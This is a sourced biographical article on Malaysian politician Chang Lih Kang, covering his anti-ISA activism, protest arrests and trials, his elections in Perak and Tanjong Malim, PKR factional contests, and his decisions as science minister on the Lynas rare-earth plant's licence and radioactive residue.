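# Chang Lih Kang: from Perak politics to Malaysia's science and technology ministry

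## Education, human rights work and the Perak state assembly, to 2018

Chang Lih Kang is a Malaysian politician who has been minister of science, technology and innovation since 3 December 2022. He comes from Ipoh, the state capital of Perak, and belongs to Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR, the People's Justice Party), which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim leads. Before entering the cabinet, he campaigned against detention without trial, sat in the Perak state assembly for ten years, and then moved to the federal parliament.

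### Parliament, states and coalitions

Malaysia is a federation with an elected 222-member lower house of parliament and an elected assembly in each state. The majority in a state assembly normally forms the state government under a chief minister. State powers are narrow. When Chang compared the work of state assembly members and MPs for Malay Mail in July 2018, he listed land, minerals, local councils and government-linked companies as state matters. Policing and criminal law are federal matters, so state assembly members cannot change the rules on public protest.

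Barisan Nasional (the National Front) governed Malaysia for six decades. Its members include the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), Chang's main opponent in Perak. For most of Chang's years in the state assembly, PKR belonged to the opposition alliance Pakatan Rakyat (the People's Alliance), which lasted from 2008 to 2015. In May 2018 Barisan lost to Pakatan Harapan (the Alliance of Hope), a later coalition that includes PKR. Civicus Monitor's *Slow progress on human rights reforms as new government approaches 100-day mark* (2018) reports that Pakatan Harapan won 113 seats. The coalition lost power in 2020 but has led the federal government again since November 2022, with Barisan as a partner. The main federal opposition is now Perikatan Nasional, a coalition formed in 2020.

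PKR has its origins in 1998, when Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad sacked his deputy, Anwar, setting off a protest movement called *reformasi* (reform). The movement led to a new party, Parti Keadilan Nasional, in 1999, which merged with the older Parti Rakyat in 2003 to form PKR. Chang traces his interest in politics to the events of 1998. He told Malay Mail that PKR's ideology attracted him and that the party was "more suitable for a multi-racial Malaysia". Chang is ethnic Chinese, and his remark makes sense as a contrast with the MCA, which organises Chinese Malaysians as a separate party within Barisan.

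### Suaram and the campaign against detention without trial

Chang earned a degree in civil engineering at Universiti Putra Malaysia. In 2004 he joined Suara Rakyat Malaysia (Suaram, "Voice of the Malaysian People"), a human rights organisation. Malaysiakini's *Ops Lalangs 19th year* recounts that former detainees founded it with a support group for detainees' families and other activists. The former detainees had been held under the Internal Security Act (ISA), a 1960 law against communist insurgents that governments later used against their critics. Police arrested 106 people under the act in one operation in 1987.

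Under the act, the police could hold a person for 60 days on suspicion alone. The minister for internal security could then order detention for two years at a time, with no limit on renewals. Courts could examine whether officials had followed the procedure, but not whether the grounds for detention were true.

Kuppusamy (2005), writing for the news agency IPS, reported on Chang's role in this campaign in September 2005, when he was Suaram's secretary. The government had just extended the detention of nine terrorism suspects, held since 2001, until September 2007. Suaram organised a demonstration of about 250 people outside the Kamunting camp, where the state held ISA detainees. Chang called detention year after year without trial "downright barbaric" and announced a nationwide campaign. Its demands included abolishing the act, trying or immediately releasing every detainee, investigating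 alleged torture and prosecuting those responsible.

The government defended the ISA as preventive. Mohamed Nazri, the minister for parliamentary affairs, argued that the detainees could not go to court because they had committed no crime, and that the state could not wait for an attack before acting. Human Rights Watch accepted the need to protect the public but replied that the government had not shown why ordinary criminal law was inadequate. In early 2006, after the government renewed the detention of five more suspects, Chang responded as spokesperson for the Abolish ISA Movement. He told Malaysiakini, for *More ISA detainees get bad news*, that after four years nobody had proved the original allegations in open court. He added that Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, who had urged the United States to close Guantanamo Bay, should first close Kamunting. Nazri also headed the parliamentary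 human rights caucus, and in that role he said that the government should charge or release anyone it had held for more than two years, which partly matched Suaram's position.

Parliament replaced the ISA in 2012 with a security law that still permits 28 days of detention without charge. According to Civicus Monitor, the new government of Chang's coalition, Pakatan Harapan, promised in July 2018 to repeal that law, but about two weeks later a deputy minister said the country still needed it.

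Chang was Suaram's campaign coordinator on detention without trial when he left the group in 2007. He told Malay Mail he had concluded that changing policy required going into politics.

Accounts differ on when he joined PKR. The Malay Mail interview gives August 2007. A 2025 profile, Free Malaysia Today's *‘Tried and tested’ Chang seeks to retain PKR veep post*, gives 2004, when the party was at a low point after a heavy election defeat. The later date is better supported because it is precise to the month, comes from an interview seven years closer to the event, and fits his account of leaving activism for politics in 2007. The earlier date appeared while Chang was seeking re-election to party office on his record of loyalty through the "dark days". This evidence is not conclusive, since he could have been a PKR member while working at Suaram. He also joined Suaram in 2004, so the two dates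 may have been confused.

### The Teja seat and the fall of the Perak government

In March 2008, less than a year after leaving Suaram, Chang stood for the MCA-held state seat of Teja, within the federal constituency of Gopeng. He beat the party's candidate, Yew Sau Kham, by 6,533 votes to 6,358, a majority of 175. He beat Yew again in 2013, by 9,732 to 7,650. Turnout rose from 68.5 to 80.8 per cent between the two elections, and Chang gained 3,199 votes to Yew's 1,292. In 2018 Chang told Malay Mail that Teja was "a relatively safe seat".

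The 2008 election also put the opposition in charge of Perak, one of five states it won, but its government there lasted less than a year. In February 2009 Pakatan Rakyat lost its majority when three of its assembly members became independents. Green Left's *Malaysia* (2009), from a left-wing newspaper sympathetic to the opposition, accused Barisan of inducing them to switch. The Sultan of Perak, the state's hereditary ruler, then dismissed Chief Minister Nizar Jamaluddin's administration and asked Barisan to govern without a new election.

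Pakatan Rakyat called for a new vote and contested the takeover in court, and the dispute was still unresolved when the assembly met on 7 May 2009. BBC's *Dozens held at Malaysian protest* (2009) described ministers scuffling and shouting inside the chamber while police made arrests outside. FORUM-ASIA's *MALAYSIA* reported that more than 70 people were arrested. Amnesty International saw that month's arrests as part of a wider crackdown on dissent under the new prime minister, Najib Razak.

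Chang's part in the crisis is clearest on 26 May, when Pakatan Rakyat began a three-day hunger strike in Ipoh to press for the dissolution of the assembly. *Police arrests in Ipoh* (Gan, 2009) gives an hour-by-hour account. At 9.30 am the police threatened to take down the strikers' tent, but held off after Chang and three colleagues negotiated with them. The strike opened at about ten with more than a hundred people present, and the police then ordered everyone to disperse. A group set out for the High Court, where village heads appointed by Pakatan Rakyat planned to sue the Barisan state government. Police arrested 14 people on the way, including Chang, and dismantled the tent. The state police chief said the gathering had no permit and the marchers had ignored an order to disperse. All 14 were released by late afternoon.

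The protests did not restore the government, and Barisan held Perak until 2018. Chang therefore spent about one of his ten years in the assembly on the government side and the rest in opposition. News reports from those years mostly show him at protests, in police stations and in court, with little about his speeches, questions or votes in the chamber.

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore lists Chang among its prominent alumni with a Master in Public Administration, class of 2015, which places the degree in his second term. Bernama, the national news agency, called it a master's in business administration when he became minister, but the school is the more reliable source on its own degrees.

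### Arrests

Chang told Free Malaysia Today in 2025 that the police had arrested him eight times. Four of the arrests match news reports from the time, beginning with the one in Ipoh in May 2009.

Police next arrested Chang in June 2011, shortly before a rally in Kuala Lumpur by Bersih 2.0, a coalition of civic groups campaigning for clean elections. He was wearing a yellow Bersih T-shirt and, according to Gan (2011) in *Bersih 2.0*, wrote on Twitter that officers had told him it incited others to attend. The home minister at the time defended such arrests by arguing that a shirt connected with an illegal activity was itself illegal. This was probably the incident that FORUM-ASIA (2011) logged on 29 June in the Perak town of Sungai Siput, where police detained 14 opposition members in Bersih shirts, including two unnamed Perak assembly members, while they were handing out Malaysian flags.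 According to the 2025 profile, Chang was arrested for attending the rally itself, on 9 July. That may be a separate arrest or a loose description of the one in June.

The third arrest, apparently in August 2011, followed a *ceramah*, an outdoor political talk, on a basketball court in Tapah. Chang was a guest speaker, and about 100 people came. He told Malaysiakini (*State rep detained over mini-ceramah in Tapah*) that PKR had applied for a permit more than a week earlier and that the police had refused it at the last moment. Officers gave the organisers 15 minutes to leave, then returned and detained Chang and a colleague under the section of the Police Act that required a permit, holding them until around midnight. Chang said PKR would stop applying for permits because "they are not going to give it to us anyway".

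In press reports, Chang's fourth arrest came in August 2015, over a #TangkapNajib ("arrest Najib") rally. The Star reported the release of Chang and seven others. Free Malaysia Today also mentions an arrest over the #KitaLawan rallies earlier that year, bringing the total to at least five. In the same interview, Chang said he had turned down money to change parties.

None of the four arrests reported at the time is known to have led to a conviction. Two prosecutions reached court, both over #KitaLawan ("we fight back"), a series of protests in Kuala Lumpur in February and March 2015. The protesters objected to the five-year prison sentence Anwar had received for sodomy that February, in a case that many observers considered political. They also opposed the goods and services tax that was about to take effect, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Maria Chin, 2 others get discharge over #KitaLawan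 rally* (2017).

### The obstruction case

Prosecutors accused Chang and five others of obstructing a Kuala Lumpur City Hall officer and his team in the city centre at 12.25 a.m. on 27 March 2015. The charge, under Section 186 of the Penal Code, carried a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine of RM10,000, or both. The other defendants included Tan Kar Hing, a fellow PKR member of the Perak assembly. One of their lawyers was Gobind Singh Deo, who later served in cabinet with Chang as digital minister.

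The prosecution called 14 witnesses. Malay Mail reported that in September 2016 the magistrate found a *prima facie* case, meaning evidence strong enough to support a conviction if unanswered, and ordered the six to present their defence. After hearing it, she acquitted them all in May 2017 because, according to Malaysiakini's *#KitaLawan six acquitted of obstructing a public official*, the defence had raised a reasonable doubt.

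PKR's youth wing, of which Chang was then secretary general, welcomed the verdict. In *KEADILAN Youth welcomes #PecatIGP decision*, Nik Nazmi argued that it in effect confirmed that the demonstration had been legal. But an acquittal for reasonable doubt means only that the prosecution failed to prove obstruction, and it leaves open whether the gathering itself was lawful.

### The Peaceful Assembly Act case

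Chang was also prosecuted under the Peaceful Assembly Act of 2012, which made it an offence to organise or join a "street protest", with a fine of up to RM10,000. In September 2015 prosecutors charged eight activists and opposition politicians under the act. Chang was charged over a rally on 21 March, along with Lee Chean Chung, a PKR assembly member from another state, and Rozan Azen Mat Rasip, an aide to a PKR member of parliament.

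Chang called the charges "an attempt to silence dissent" in remarks published in Malay Mail, and said they went against the spirit of the constitution, which guarantees a right to peaceful assembly. Human Rights Watch found the ban vague and too broad. It also pointed out that prosecutors had waited about six months, then acted days after a very large Bersih rally that several of the accused had helped to lead.

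On 9 August 2017 a magistrate found a *prima facie* case against the three men and ordered them to enter their defence. They asked the High Court to refer the constitutionality of the charge to the Federal Court, the country's highest court. In December 2017 the prosecution appealed against a magistrate's acquittal of Adam Adli, a student activist tried over another #KitaLawan rally. Because both cases raised similar constitutional issues, a High Court judge suspended Chang's trial until that appeal ended, as The Sun's *Court grants 'KitaLawan' trio stay of trial* reported.

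Prosecutors withdrew the appeal in October 2018, five months after the change of federal government, according to The Star's *Ordeal over prosecution withdraws appeal against Adam Adlis acquittal* (2018). By then, a court had acquitted three more of the eight, including Maria Chin Abdullah, the former head of Bersih.

The outcome of the case against Chang, Lee and Rozan is unknown. A fine of RM2,000 or more is unlikely, because the constitution bars anyone fined that much from parliament unless they receive a free pardon, and Chang has been a member since May 2018. A smaller fine would not have disqualified him. Free Malaysia Today's *Good news for Tebrau MP as prosecution withdraws appeal on fine* (2018) describes another assembly case, in which a judge had cut a member's fine from RM5,000 to RM1,500, just under the limit. But prosecutors were abandoning such cases in 2018, and the most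 likely outcome is that they dropped Chang's too.

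## Elections to parliament and party office, from 2018

### Taking Tanjong Malim

In the May 2018 general election, Chang left the Teja seat to another PKR candidate and stood for the federal parliament in Tanjong Malim, in southern Perak. The MCA had held Tanjong Malim for decades. It was one of only seven seats the party kept in 2013, when its secretary-general, Ong Ka Chuan, won there by 4,328 votes.

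Two months before the 2018 general election, Chang explained in Malaysiakini's *PKR rep seeks to unseat MCA's Tanjong Malim titan in GE14* why he thought he could win Tanjong Malim. On 2013 figures, 53 per cent of the voters were Malay, 27 per cent Chinese and 14 per cent Indian. He said about half the Malay voters were settlers under Felda, a federal scheme that gave poor rural families plantation land. Felda areas had long voted for Barisan, but Chang expected Malay support to move towards Pakatan Harapan. He argued that the coalition could not win federal power without ethnically mixed seats like this one, and denied that he was committing "political suicide".

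Accounts differ on whose idea the move was. Before the 2018 election, Chang told Malaysiakini that PKR had decided on it in 2016. In July 2018 he told Malay Mail that he had asked the party leadership for the seat in 2016. The 2025 profile in Free Malaysia Today says instead that PKR asked him in 2018 and he "didn't hesitate". The two statements from 2018 are consistent if Chang made the request and the leadership agreed, and they were made much closer to the event. The later version suited Chang, who was then running for party office and prided himself on never having been asked to stand in a safe seat.

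Chang was new to the area and had no network. He told Malay Mail that residents resisted him at first and that he won them over "by providing services". He still began the campaign as the underdog, but said that by the day before polling he knew he could win. He attributed this to the goods and services tax and infighting among Barisan's member parties. One of those parties, the MCA, did have an internal dispute. Its Perak chairman, Mah Hang Soon, wanted Ong's seat, and in March the party had still not chosen between the two men. Mah eventually got the nomination. It is hard to tell how much either factor counted locally, because Barisan lost seats across the country on polling day.

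Chang received 24,672 votes to Mah's 19,314, a majority of 5,358. A third candidate, from the Islamist party PAS, took 10,311. PAS had been PKR's ally in Pakatan Rakyat until 2015, so its candidacy divided the old opposition vote.

As a new MP, Chang named two priorities, foreign affairs and the land problems of farmers in Tanjong Malim. He said the previous government had neglected foreign affairs, and mentioned the disputes over the Spratly Islands and Pulau Batu Puteh, an islet at the entrance to the Singapore Strait, and the rivalry between the United States and China in South-East Asia. The farmers grew produce for export on land they did not own, and Chang promised to help them talk to the Perak government. Land is a state matter, so as a federal MP he could only act as a go-between. Pakatan Harapan governed Perak until March 2020.

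### Vice-president, and the defections of 2020

On 28 December 2018 Anwar, by then PKR's president, appointed Chang a vice-president. Vice-presidents rank third in the party, after the president and deputy president. Members elect four of them, and the president can appoint others. Anwar also appointed Rafizi Ramli, a party strategist whose career later became closely tied to Chang's.

PKR split 14 months later, in February 2020, when its deputy president, Azmin Ali, and ten other MPs broke away. Bersatu, the party of Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, left Pakatan Harapan at the same time, and the coalition lost its majority. Muhyiddin Yassin of Bersatu became prime minister with the support of the defectors, Barisan and PAS. This alliance gave rise to Perikatan Nasional. Two of Chang's fellow vice-presidents, Zuraida Kamaruddin and Ali Biju, were among the PKR MPs who left in 2020, and a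 third, Xavier Jayakumar, quit the party in 2021.

Chang stayed in PKR and went into opposition with it. In March 2025, he wrote on Facebook that PKR had "hit rock bottom and faced betrayal", according to Bernama's *Chang to Defend PKR Vice-President Post* (2025). He was probably referring to the betrayal of 2020. He also says he refused offers of money, but he did not say when they were made.

### The 2022 party election

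Chang won a PKR vice-presidency in May 2022, coming second among 17 candidates for the four elected posts. *PKR veep race* (Dzulqarnain, 2022) reported on 30 May, after counting had finished in every state, that he had received 40,970 votes. Members then complained of foul play, and the party commissioned a forensic audit of the digital voting records. The audited count, which New Straits Times (2022) published in July, gave him 34,939 votes.

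The lower number is the final one. Malay Mail (2022) repeated it when the election committee formally announced the new leadership later that month. The committee's chairman, Zaliha Mustafa, said the auditors had found attempts to hack the results and had recommended updating the voting records. The corrections did not single Chang out. All four winners lost between 12 and 15 per cent of their earlier totals, and their order stayed the same:

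| Vice-president | Count of 30 May | Audited count |
|---|---|---|
| Amirudin Shari | 52,838 | 46,075 |
| Chang Lih Kang | 40,970 | 34,939 |
| Nik Nazmi Nik Ahmad | 40,410 | 34,496 |
| Aminuddin Harun | 38,650 | 33,230 |

The result made Chang the highest-ranking ethnic Chinese leader in PKR. He led the party's Ipoh Timur division in 2018 and has also chaired the party in Perak.

In the same election, Rafizi beat the party's secretary-general, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, for the deputy presidency by 16,668 votes. *Forensic audit affirms Rafizi is PKR no. 2* (Supramaniam, 2022) described Chang, Nik Nazmi and Aminuddin as aligned with Rafizi.

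### Holding the seat in November 2022

Chang defended Tanjong Malim at the general election that November. Mah stood again for the MCA. Perikatan, which PAS had joined, nominated Nolee Ashilin Radzi of Bersatu, and three minor candidates also stood.

| Tanjong Malim | 2018 votes | 2018 share | 2022 votes | 2022 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang (PKR) | 24,672 | 45.4% | 25,140 | 36.1% |
| Mah (MCA) | 19,314 | 35.6% | 20,963 | 30.1% |
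| PAS (2018), Perikatan (2022) | 10,311 | 19.0% | 21,599 | 31.0% |
| Others | – | – | 1,969 | 2.8% |
| All valid votes | 54,297 | 100% | 69,671 | 100% |
| Chang's majority | 5,358 | | 3,541 | |

The Star's *GE15* puts his 2022 share at 35.5 per cent, probably because it counts spoilt ballots in the total.

Chang's vote rose by 468 while his share fell by more than nine percentage points, both because the electorate had grown by over a third. Malaysia had lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 and begun registering voters automatically. Turnout in Tanjong Malim dropped from 81 to 74 per cent, but the number of valid votes rose by 15,374. Chang's gain equals 3 per cent of that increase and Mah's 11 per cent. Perikatan won 11,288 more votes than PAS had in 2018, equal to 73 per cent of the increase. Some of Perikatan's votes may have come from former Chang or Mah supporters, so the figures do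 not show how the new voters voted.

Malaysia elects MPs by simple plurality, so the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. In 2022, nearly two thirds of voters chose someone other than Chang, but they divided almost evenly between Perikatan and the MCA, which helped him win. By a rough calculation, if Nolee had not stood and all of Perikatan's voters had chosen between Chang and Mah, Mah would have needed about 60 per cent of them to win. On the same assumption, Mah would have needed about 76 per cent of the PAS vote in 2018. If Mah had stood aside in 2022 instead, Nolee would have needed about 58 per cent of the MCA's voters.

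Nobody knows how those people would have voted. But 60 per cent would not have been hard to reach, since Perikatan drew mainly on Malay voters, many of whom had backed Barisan in the past. Chang could well have lost to a single strong opponent in 2022, but such a loss was much less likely in 2018.

Chang beat Barisan's candidate for the second time, but no coalition won a majority in parliament. Barisan then agreed to support Anwar as prime minister, and Chang entered the cabinet in December.

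### Re-election in 2025 on the losing side

By the next party election, in May 2025, being close to Rafizi had become a liability. Fulcrum's *Rafizi and Nik Nazmi's "Kamikaze" Mission* (2026), an analysis by the economist Lee Hwok-Aun, traces the decline in Rafizi's relations with Anwar. In April 2025 several of Rafizi's allies lost their posts as local party leaders, amid allegations of voting irregularities. Anwar's daughter, Nurul Izzah, then entered the race for deputy president late, despite earlier signals that nobody would contest the top two posts. She beat Rafizi by 9,803 votes to 3,866.

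Chang was one of Rafizi's running mates, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Amirudin, Aminuddin, Chang retain vice-presidency, Ramanan secures 4th veep spot* (2025). The Star's *Candidates aligned with Nurul Izzah, Rafizi succeed in PKR elections* also placed him in that camp. He kept his vice-presidency but finished last of the four winners with 5,757 votes, 132 behind Aminuddin. The party did not publish the losing candidates' totals, so his margin over fifth place is unknown. Nik Nazmi lost his vice-presidency.

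Chang received 34,939 votes in 2022, when every party member could vote, and 5,757 in 2025, when only 32,030 delegates could, so the drop does not measure a loss of popularity. At least 1,891 of his 2025 votes came from delegates who did not back Rafizi, even if everyone who backed Rafizi also voted for Chang. He kept his post because of this support from outside his own side, without which he would have had fewer than 4,000 votes.

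Rafizi and Nik Nazmi, who had both lost their party posts, resigned from the cabinet within days. On 28 May a WhatsApp message claimed that 11 PKR MPs, including Chang, had withdrawn their support for Anwar. Chang, a former ally of the two ministers who had kept his own party post, called this "nonsense", according to Free Malaysia Today's *PKR veep rubbishes claims 11 MPs retracting support for Anwar* (2025). He said that the two had stepped down in the spirit of democracy, and in Bernama's *Chang, Tan Deny Withdrawing Support for Anwar* (2025) he added that "others need not sully the waters".

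### Rafizi's new party

Over the following year, Rafizi attacked Anwar and PKR and alleged corruption. In February 2026 the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission opened an investigation into Rafizi over a RM1.1 billion deal that his former ministry had arranged with the chip designer Arm. On 17 May he and Nik Nazmi announced they were leaving PKR to take over a little-known party, Parti Bersama Malaysia (Bersama, "together").

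Rafizi and Nik Nazmi also gave up their seats in parliament. After the upheaval of 2020, Malaysia had amended its constitution so that MPs lose their seats if they leave the party they were elected for. PKR ended both men's membership the same day. The Vibes' *Rafizi, Nik Nazmi; PKR membership terminated* (2026) names five other PKR MPs who attended the launch, including Lee Chean Chung but not Chang. Lee had stood trial with Chang over the #KitaLawan rally of March 2015. *Lee Chean Chung ikut jejak Wong Chen sertai Bersama* (Asrol, 2026) reports that Lee joined Bersama too in October 2026.

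Bersama presents itself as a multiracial reform movement, similar to what first drew Chang to PKR. According to Aliran's *Bersama, Malaysia's new 'kid' on the block*, it intends to contest elections without coalition partners, in both government and opposition seats. In June 2026, before a state election in Johor, Chang said that any party was free to stand and that Bersama's entry was part of democracy. The Star's *Any party free to contest in Johor polls* (2026) presented this as playing down the challenge. His response was courteous to former allies and convenient for a vice-president whose party had just lost two of its best-known figures.

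### The next general election

Pakatan Harapan lost the Johor and Negeri Sembilan elections. The Star's *Pakatan to conduct post-mortem on defeats in Johor and Negri polls* (2026) reported that the coalition would meet on 8 August to review its strategy for the general election. In September, there was talk that tension between Pakatan and Barisan ministers had led to shorter cabinet meetings. Chang denied this in Malaysiakini's *No fighting between Harapan and Umno, says PKR veep* (2026) and said relations between the parties had not changed.

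Those relations matter in Tanjong Malim. If Barisan left the seat to PKR, Chang would need much of the MCA's vote to beat a single Perikatan candidate. If the MCA stood again, his opponents would still be divided, but Bersama might take votes from him. Lee Hwok-Aun expects the new party to do best in cities, and Tanjong Malim has many rural voters, but Chang won in 2022 by only about 5 per cent of the valid vote.

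The next general election must take place before February 2028. On 25 November 2026, the prime minister suggested a date shortly before or after 31 August 2027 (The Star, *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar*, 2026). Chang is not known to have said whether he will defend his seat. When Free Malaysia Today suggested to him in May 2025 that PKR had disappointed some of its supporters, he asked them to judge the party on its performance in the years remaining before the election.

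## The science ministry and its main decisions, from December 2022

### Appointment and portfolio

Anwar brought Chang into his first cabinet on 3 December 2022. Bernama reported the post as "Science and Technology Minister", because the new government had dropped "innovation" from the ministry's name. The word was back by 15 February 2023, when Chang signed a press statement as minister of science, technology and innovation.

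The ministry, known as MOSTI, is small, with a 2026 budget of about RM1.28 billion, roughly 0.3 per cent of federal spending. It awards research grants and oversees the Malaysian Space Agency, the Department of Chemistry and the Malaysian Nuclear Agency, which does nuclear research. It also finances young technology companies through an agency called Cradle Fund. Chang's first deputy was Arthur Joseph Kurup, and Mohammad Yusof Apdal replaced him in 2023.

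From 2018 to 2020 a single ministry handled science, energy and the environment. Muhyiddin's government split it up, and MOSTI has not controlled general energy policy since. It kept responsibility for atomic energy, which gives the minister an unusual amount of power over one foreign company.

### The waste at Gebeng

Lynas is an Australian producer of rare earths, a group of metals used in electric cars, phones and many other products. Its plant at Gebeng, in the east-coast state of Pahang, is the largest commercial source of separated rare earths outside China, according to AFP's *Malaysia renews Lynas licence despite waste concerns* (2026).

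Lynas mines the ore at Mount Weld in Western Australia and ships a concentrate to Gebeng. The plant treats the concentrate with acid to break down the minerals ("cracking"), then dissolves the rare earths in water ("leaching"). Thorium, a naturally radioactive metal in the ore, stays behind in a solid called water leach purification residue. According to Chang's *Lynas License Renewal* (2023), by the end of 2022 the plant had processed 698,000 tonnes of concentrate and produced about 1.08 million tonnes of residue, or about a tonne and a half of waste for every tonne of concentrate.

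The residue is only weakly radioactive, but it will remain so indefinitely because thorium decays very slowly. The legal limit is one becquerel per gram, or one atomic decay per second in each gram. Below that level, the licensing authorities do not count material as radioactive waste and the Atomic Energy Licensing Act does not apply, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Lynas Malaysia's operating licence renewed* (2023). Residue under the limit would still be "scheduled waste", the Malaysian legal term for hazardous industrial waste.

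Many Malaysians associate rare earths with Bukit Merah, near Chang's home city of Ipoh, where a Mitsubishi Chemical refinery closed in 1992. Overland (2019) reported that the cleanup cost an estimated US$100 million and that residents blamed the refinery for birth defects and leukaemia. Before Lynas opened its Gebeng plant in 2012, the government planned six public forums about it. Lynas attended neither of the first two, and the organisers cancelled the rest. Around that time, opponents founded Save Malaysia, Stop Lynas, which held rallies and sent petitions for most of the following decade.

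### The 2023 licence and the appeal

When Chang took office, Lynas was working under a licence from March 2020 with four conditions that it wanted removed. Together they required the company to move cracking and leaching abroad by July 2023 and to stop importing radioactive raw material after that. Other processing at Gebeng could continue. Lynas was building a cracking and leaching plant at Kalgoorlie in Western Australia, and Malaysian officials who visited in December 2022 found it 70 to 80 per cent complete.

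The Atomic Energy Licensing Board, the regulator under MOSTI, considered the matter on 19 January 2023 and renewed the licence for three years, to 2 March 2026, but refused to drop the conditions. Chang backed the board in his February statement. He accepted that the industry was important but wrote that "no party has the right to continuously produce radioactive waste in our homeland".

Lynas replied in *Malaysian Operating Licence Renewed* (2023) that its four licences before 2020 contained no such conditions and that it had decided to invest on that basis. It also cited four independent scientific reviews, two of them by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which found the plant low-risk and compliant with regulations. These reviews are good evidence that the plant operated safely, but they do not settle Chang's objection to the growing pile of long-lived waste, because a well-run plant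 can still produce more waste than the public is willing to keep in the country.

Under section 32 of the act, a company can appeal to the minister against the board's decision. The minister may confirm the decision, set it aside or make any other order he thinks fit, and the act bars courts from reviewing the result. So Chang had to judge an appeal against conditions he had publicly defended in February.

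The hearing took place on 28 April. On 8 May, in *Keputusan Rayuan Lynas Malaysia Sdn Bhd* (2023), Chang refused to remove the four conditions but let cracking and leaching continue until 31 December, an extension of about six months. He cited the effect on the global supply of rare earths. Lynas announced in *Malaysian Operating Licence Update* (2023) that it would seek further review, and despite the wording of section 32, the High Court in Kuala Lumpur gave it permission to proceed.

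### The reversal of October 2023

On 24 October 2023, with the court case still open, Chang announced that the board had amended two of the four conditions. Lynas could go on importing concentrate, and cracking and leaching it at Gebeng, until the licence ended in March 2026. The company had proposed a way of extracting thorium from the residue, and The Star's *Lynas' licensing terms revised* (2023) sets out the terms as Chang described them:

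- Lynas had until December 2025 to take the technology from the laboratory through a pilot plant to commercial use.
- The residue had to come below 1 Bq/g.
- One per cent of the Malaysian subsidiary's gross revenue, around RM25 million, would pay for research on thorium extraction. According to Lynas Rare Earths' *Malaysian Licence Updated* (2023), the previous rate was 0.5 per cent.
- Lynas also had to build a permanent disposal facility for the residue.

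Chang called this a "win-win situation". He said the separated thorium would make up only 0.25 per cent of the waste, and Lynas could sell it to countries with nuclear power plants. Almost all power reactors run on uranium, so such a market hardly exists. The better argument was that extraction might also deal with the residue already at Gebeng, which moving the process to Australia would not have done.

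He also said the change was "not a softening of position" because the aim was still to stop radioactive waste from accumulating, according to Engineering News' *Malaysia allows Lynas to import radioactive raw material until 2026*. The aim may have been the same, but the new condition was weaker. The old one banned an activity from a fixed date, and an inspector could easily have checked whether Lynas had obeyed. The new one let the activity continue in return for a technology that nobody had yet used at industrial scale.

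It is also unclear how binding the December 2025 deadline was. Chang presented it as an obligation to achieve a result, but the company's announcement mentioned a commitment to fund research and no deadline for success. Sahabat Alam Malaysia, the Malaysian member of Friends of the Earth, later described the condition similarly to the company, as a duty to conduct research aimed at reaching 1 Bq/g. Activists asked for more openness about the decision at the time (Newsday, *Activists demand transparency over Malaysia's move to extend Lynas Rare Earths operations*, 2023).

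### Ten more years

The deadline passed with no industrial process in place. On 3 February 2026 Chang told Malaysiakini that trials had removed all the thorium from the imported concentrate and 92 per cent of it from the residue. But he said that treating a sample was different from processing tonnes of ore, and that Lynas would get more time. He also said Malaysia would eventually require the company to remove the thorium in Australia before shipping.

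A month later the Department of Atomic Energy renewed the licence for ten years, from 3 March 2026 to 2 March 2036. The Star's *Lynas given 10-year licence extension, but with stricter conditions, says Chang* (2026) lists the main terms. Lynas must stop producing radioactive residue by 2031 and may not build another permanent disposal facility for it. The company must also keep spending 1 per cent of gross sales on research, and the licence will be reviewed after the first five years. The conditions Chang announced did not include extraction in Australia.

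Chang has described the 2031 condition in different ways. He has sometimes said that production of the residue itself would end, but in Bernama's *Lynas' Operating License Renewal Granted by Atomic Energy Dept* (2026), he said that production of "radioactive residues" must cease. The second version would let Lynas continue cracking and leaching at Gebeng after 2031 if the waste stayed below 1 Bq/g. He probably meant this version, because it fits his plan for thorium-free imports and his assurance that the company can keep operating if it complies.

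The timetable is tight by Chang's own estimate. In a Facebook post reported in The Star's *Rare earths firm Lynas gets 10-year licence under strict terms* (2026), he wrote that the laboratory project had finished in 2025 with "very promising results" and that moving from laboratory to industrial scale typically takes seven to ten years. That would mean 2032 to 2035, but he gave Lynas five years and said it had committed to meeting the target. By the same estimate, the two years he allowed in 2023 look unrealistic from the start.

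Lynas welcomed the "greater investment certainty". It made its announcement before the government did, which Chang attributed to stock exchange rules and the early opening of the Australian market. He told Malay Mail that the renewal was "not an act of betrayal", since what "we" had always protested against was the continued accumulation of radioactive waste. The MCA was part of a coalition supporting the government, but its youth wing responded to the renewal by asking where the Democratic Action Party, PKR's partner in Pakatan Harapan, had "disappeared to", as Focus Malaysia's *Lynas Malaysia licence renewal* reported.

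Sahabat Alam Malaysia made the most detailed criticism in *Grave Concerns Over Renewal of Lynas Licence* (2026), calling the new conditions a "smokescreen". The group pointed out that the first licence, in 2012, had already required research into recycling and reducing the residue, and that there was no sign cracking and leaching had moved overseas, although the 2020 licence required this. It wanted all the waste sent to Australia, which it says Lynas originally promised. Chang ruled that out for the existing residue, which will stay in the disposal facility at Gebeng.

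The group has good reason for its distrust. Chang has announced all three extensions of the deadline for ending radioactive residue, from July 2023 to December 2023, then to December 2025, and now to 2031. In February 2023 he expected the total residue to reach 1.2 million tonnes by July and then stop growing. By 31 October 2026 Lynas had moved 1.46 million tonnes into the disposal facility, according to The Star's *Lynas permanent disposal facility nearly 80% done, monitored by Atomic Energy Dept* (2026). If both figures use the same measure, the plant has produced at least 260,000 tonnes more than he expected.

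The 2026 licence has one advantage over the 2023 amendment. Its ban on another disposal facility limits how much radioactive residue Lynas can store permanently, whatever happens to the technology. If Lynas has missed the licence condition by the 2031 review, the government will have to decide whether to enforce it, which could mean shutting part of a plant that customers outside China depend on. Ministers have so far avoided that choice each time it came up.

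The existing facility is also behind schedule. In March 2026 Chang said it was 75 per cent complete and would be finished by the end of the year. Eight months later it was 79 per cent complete.

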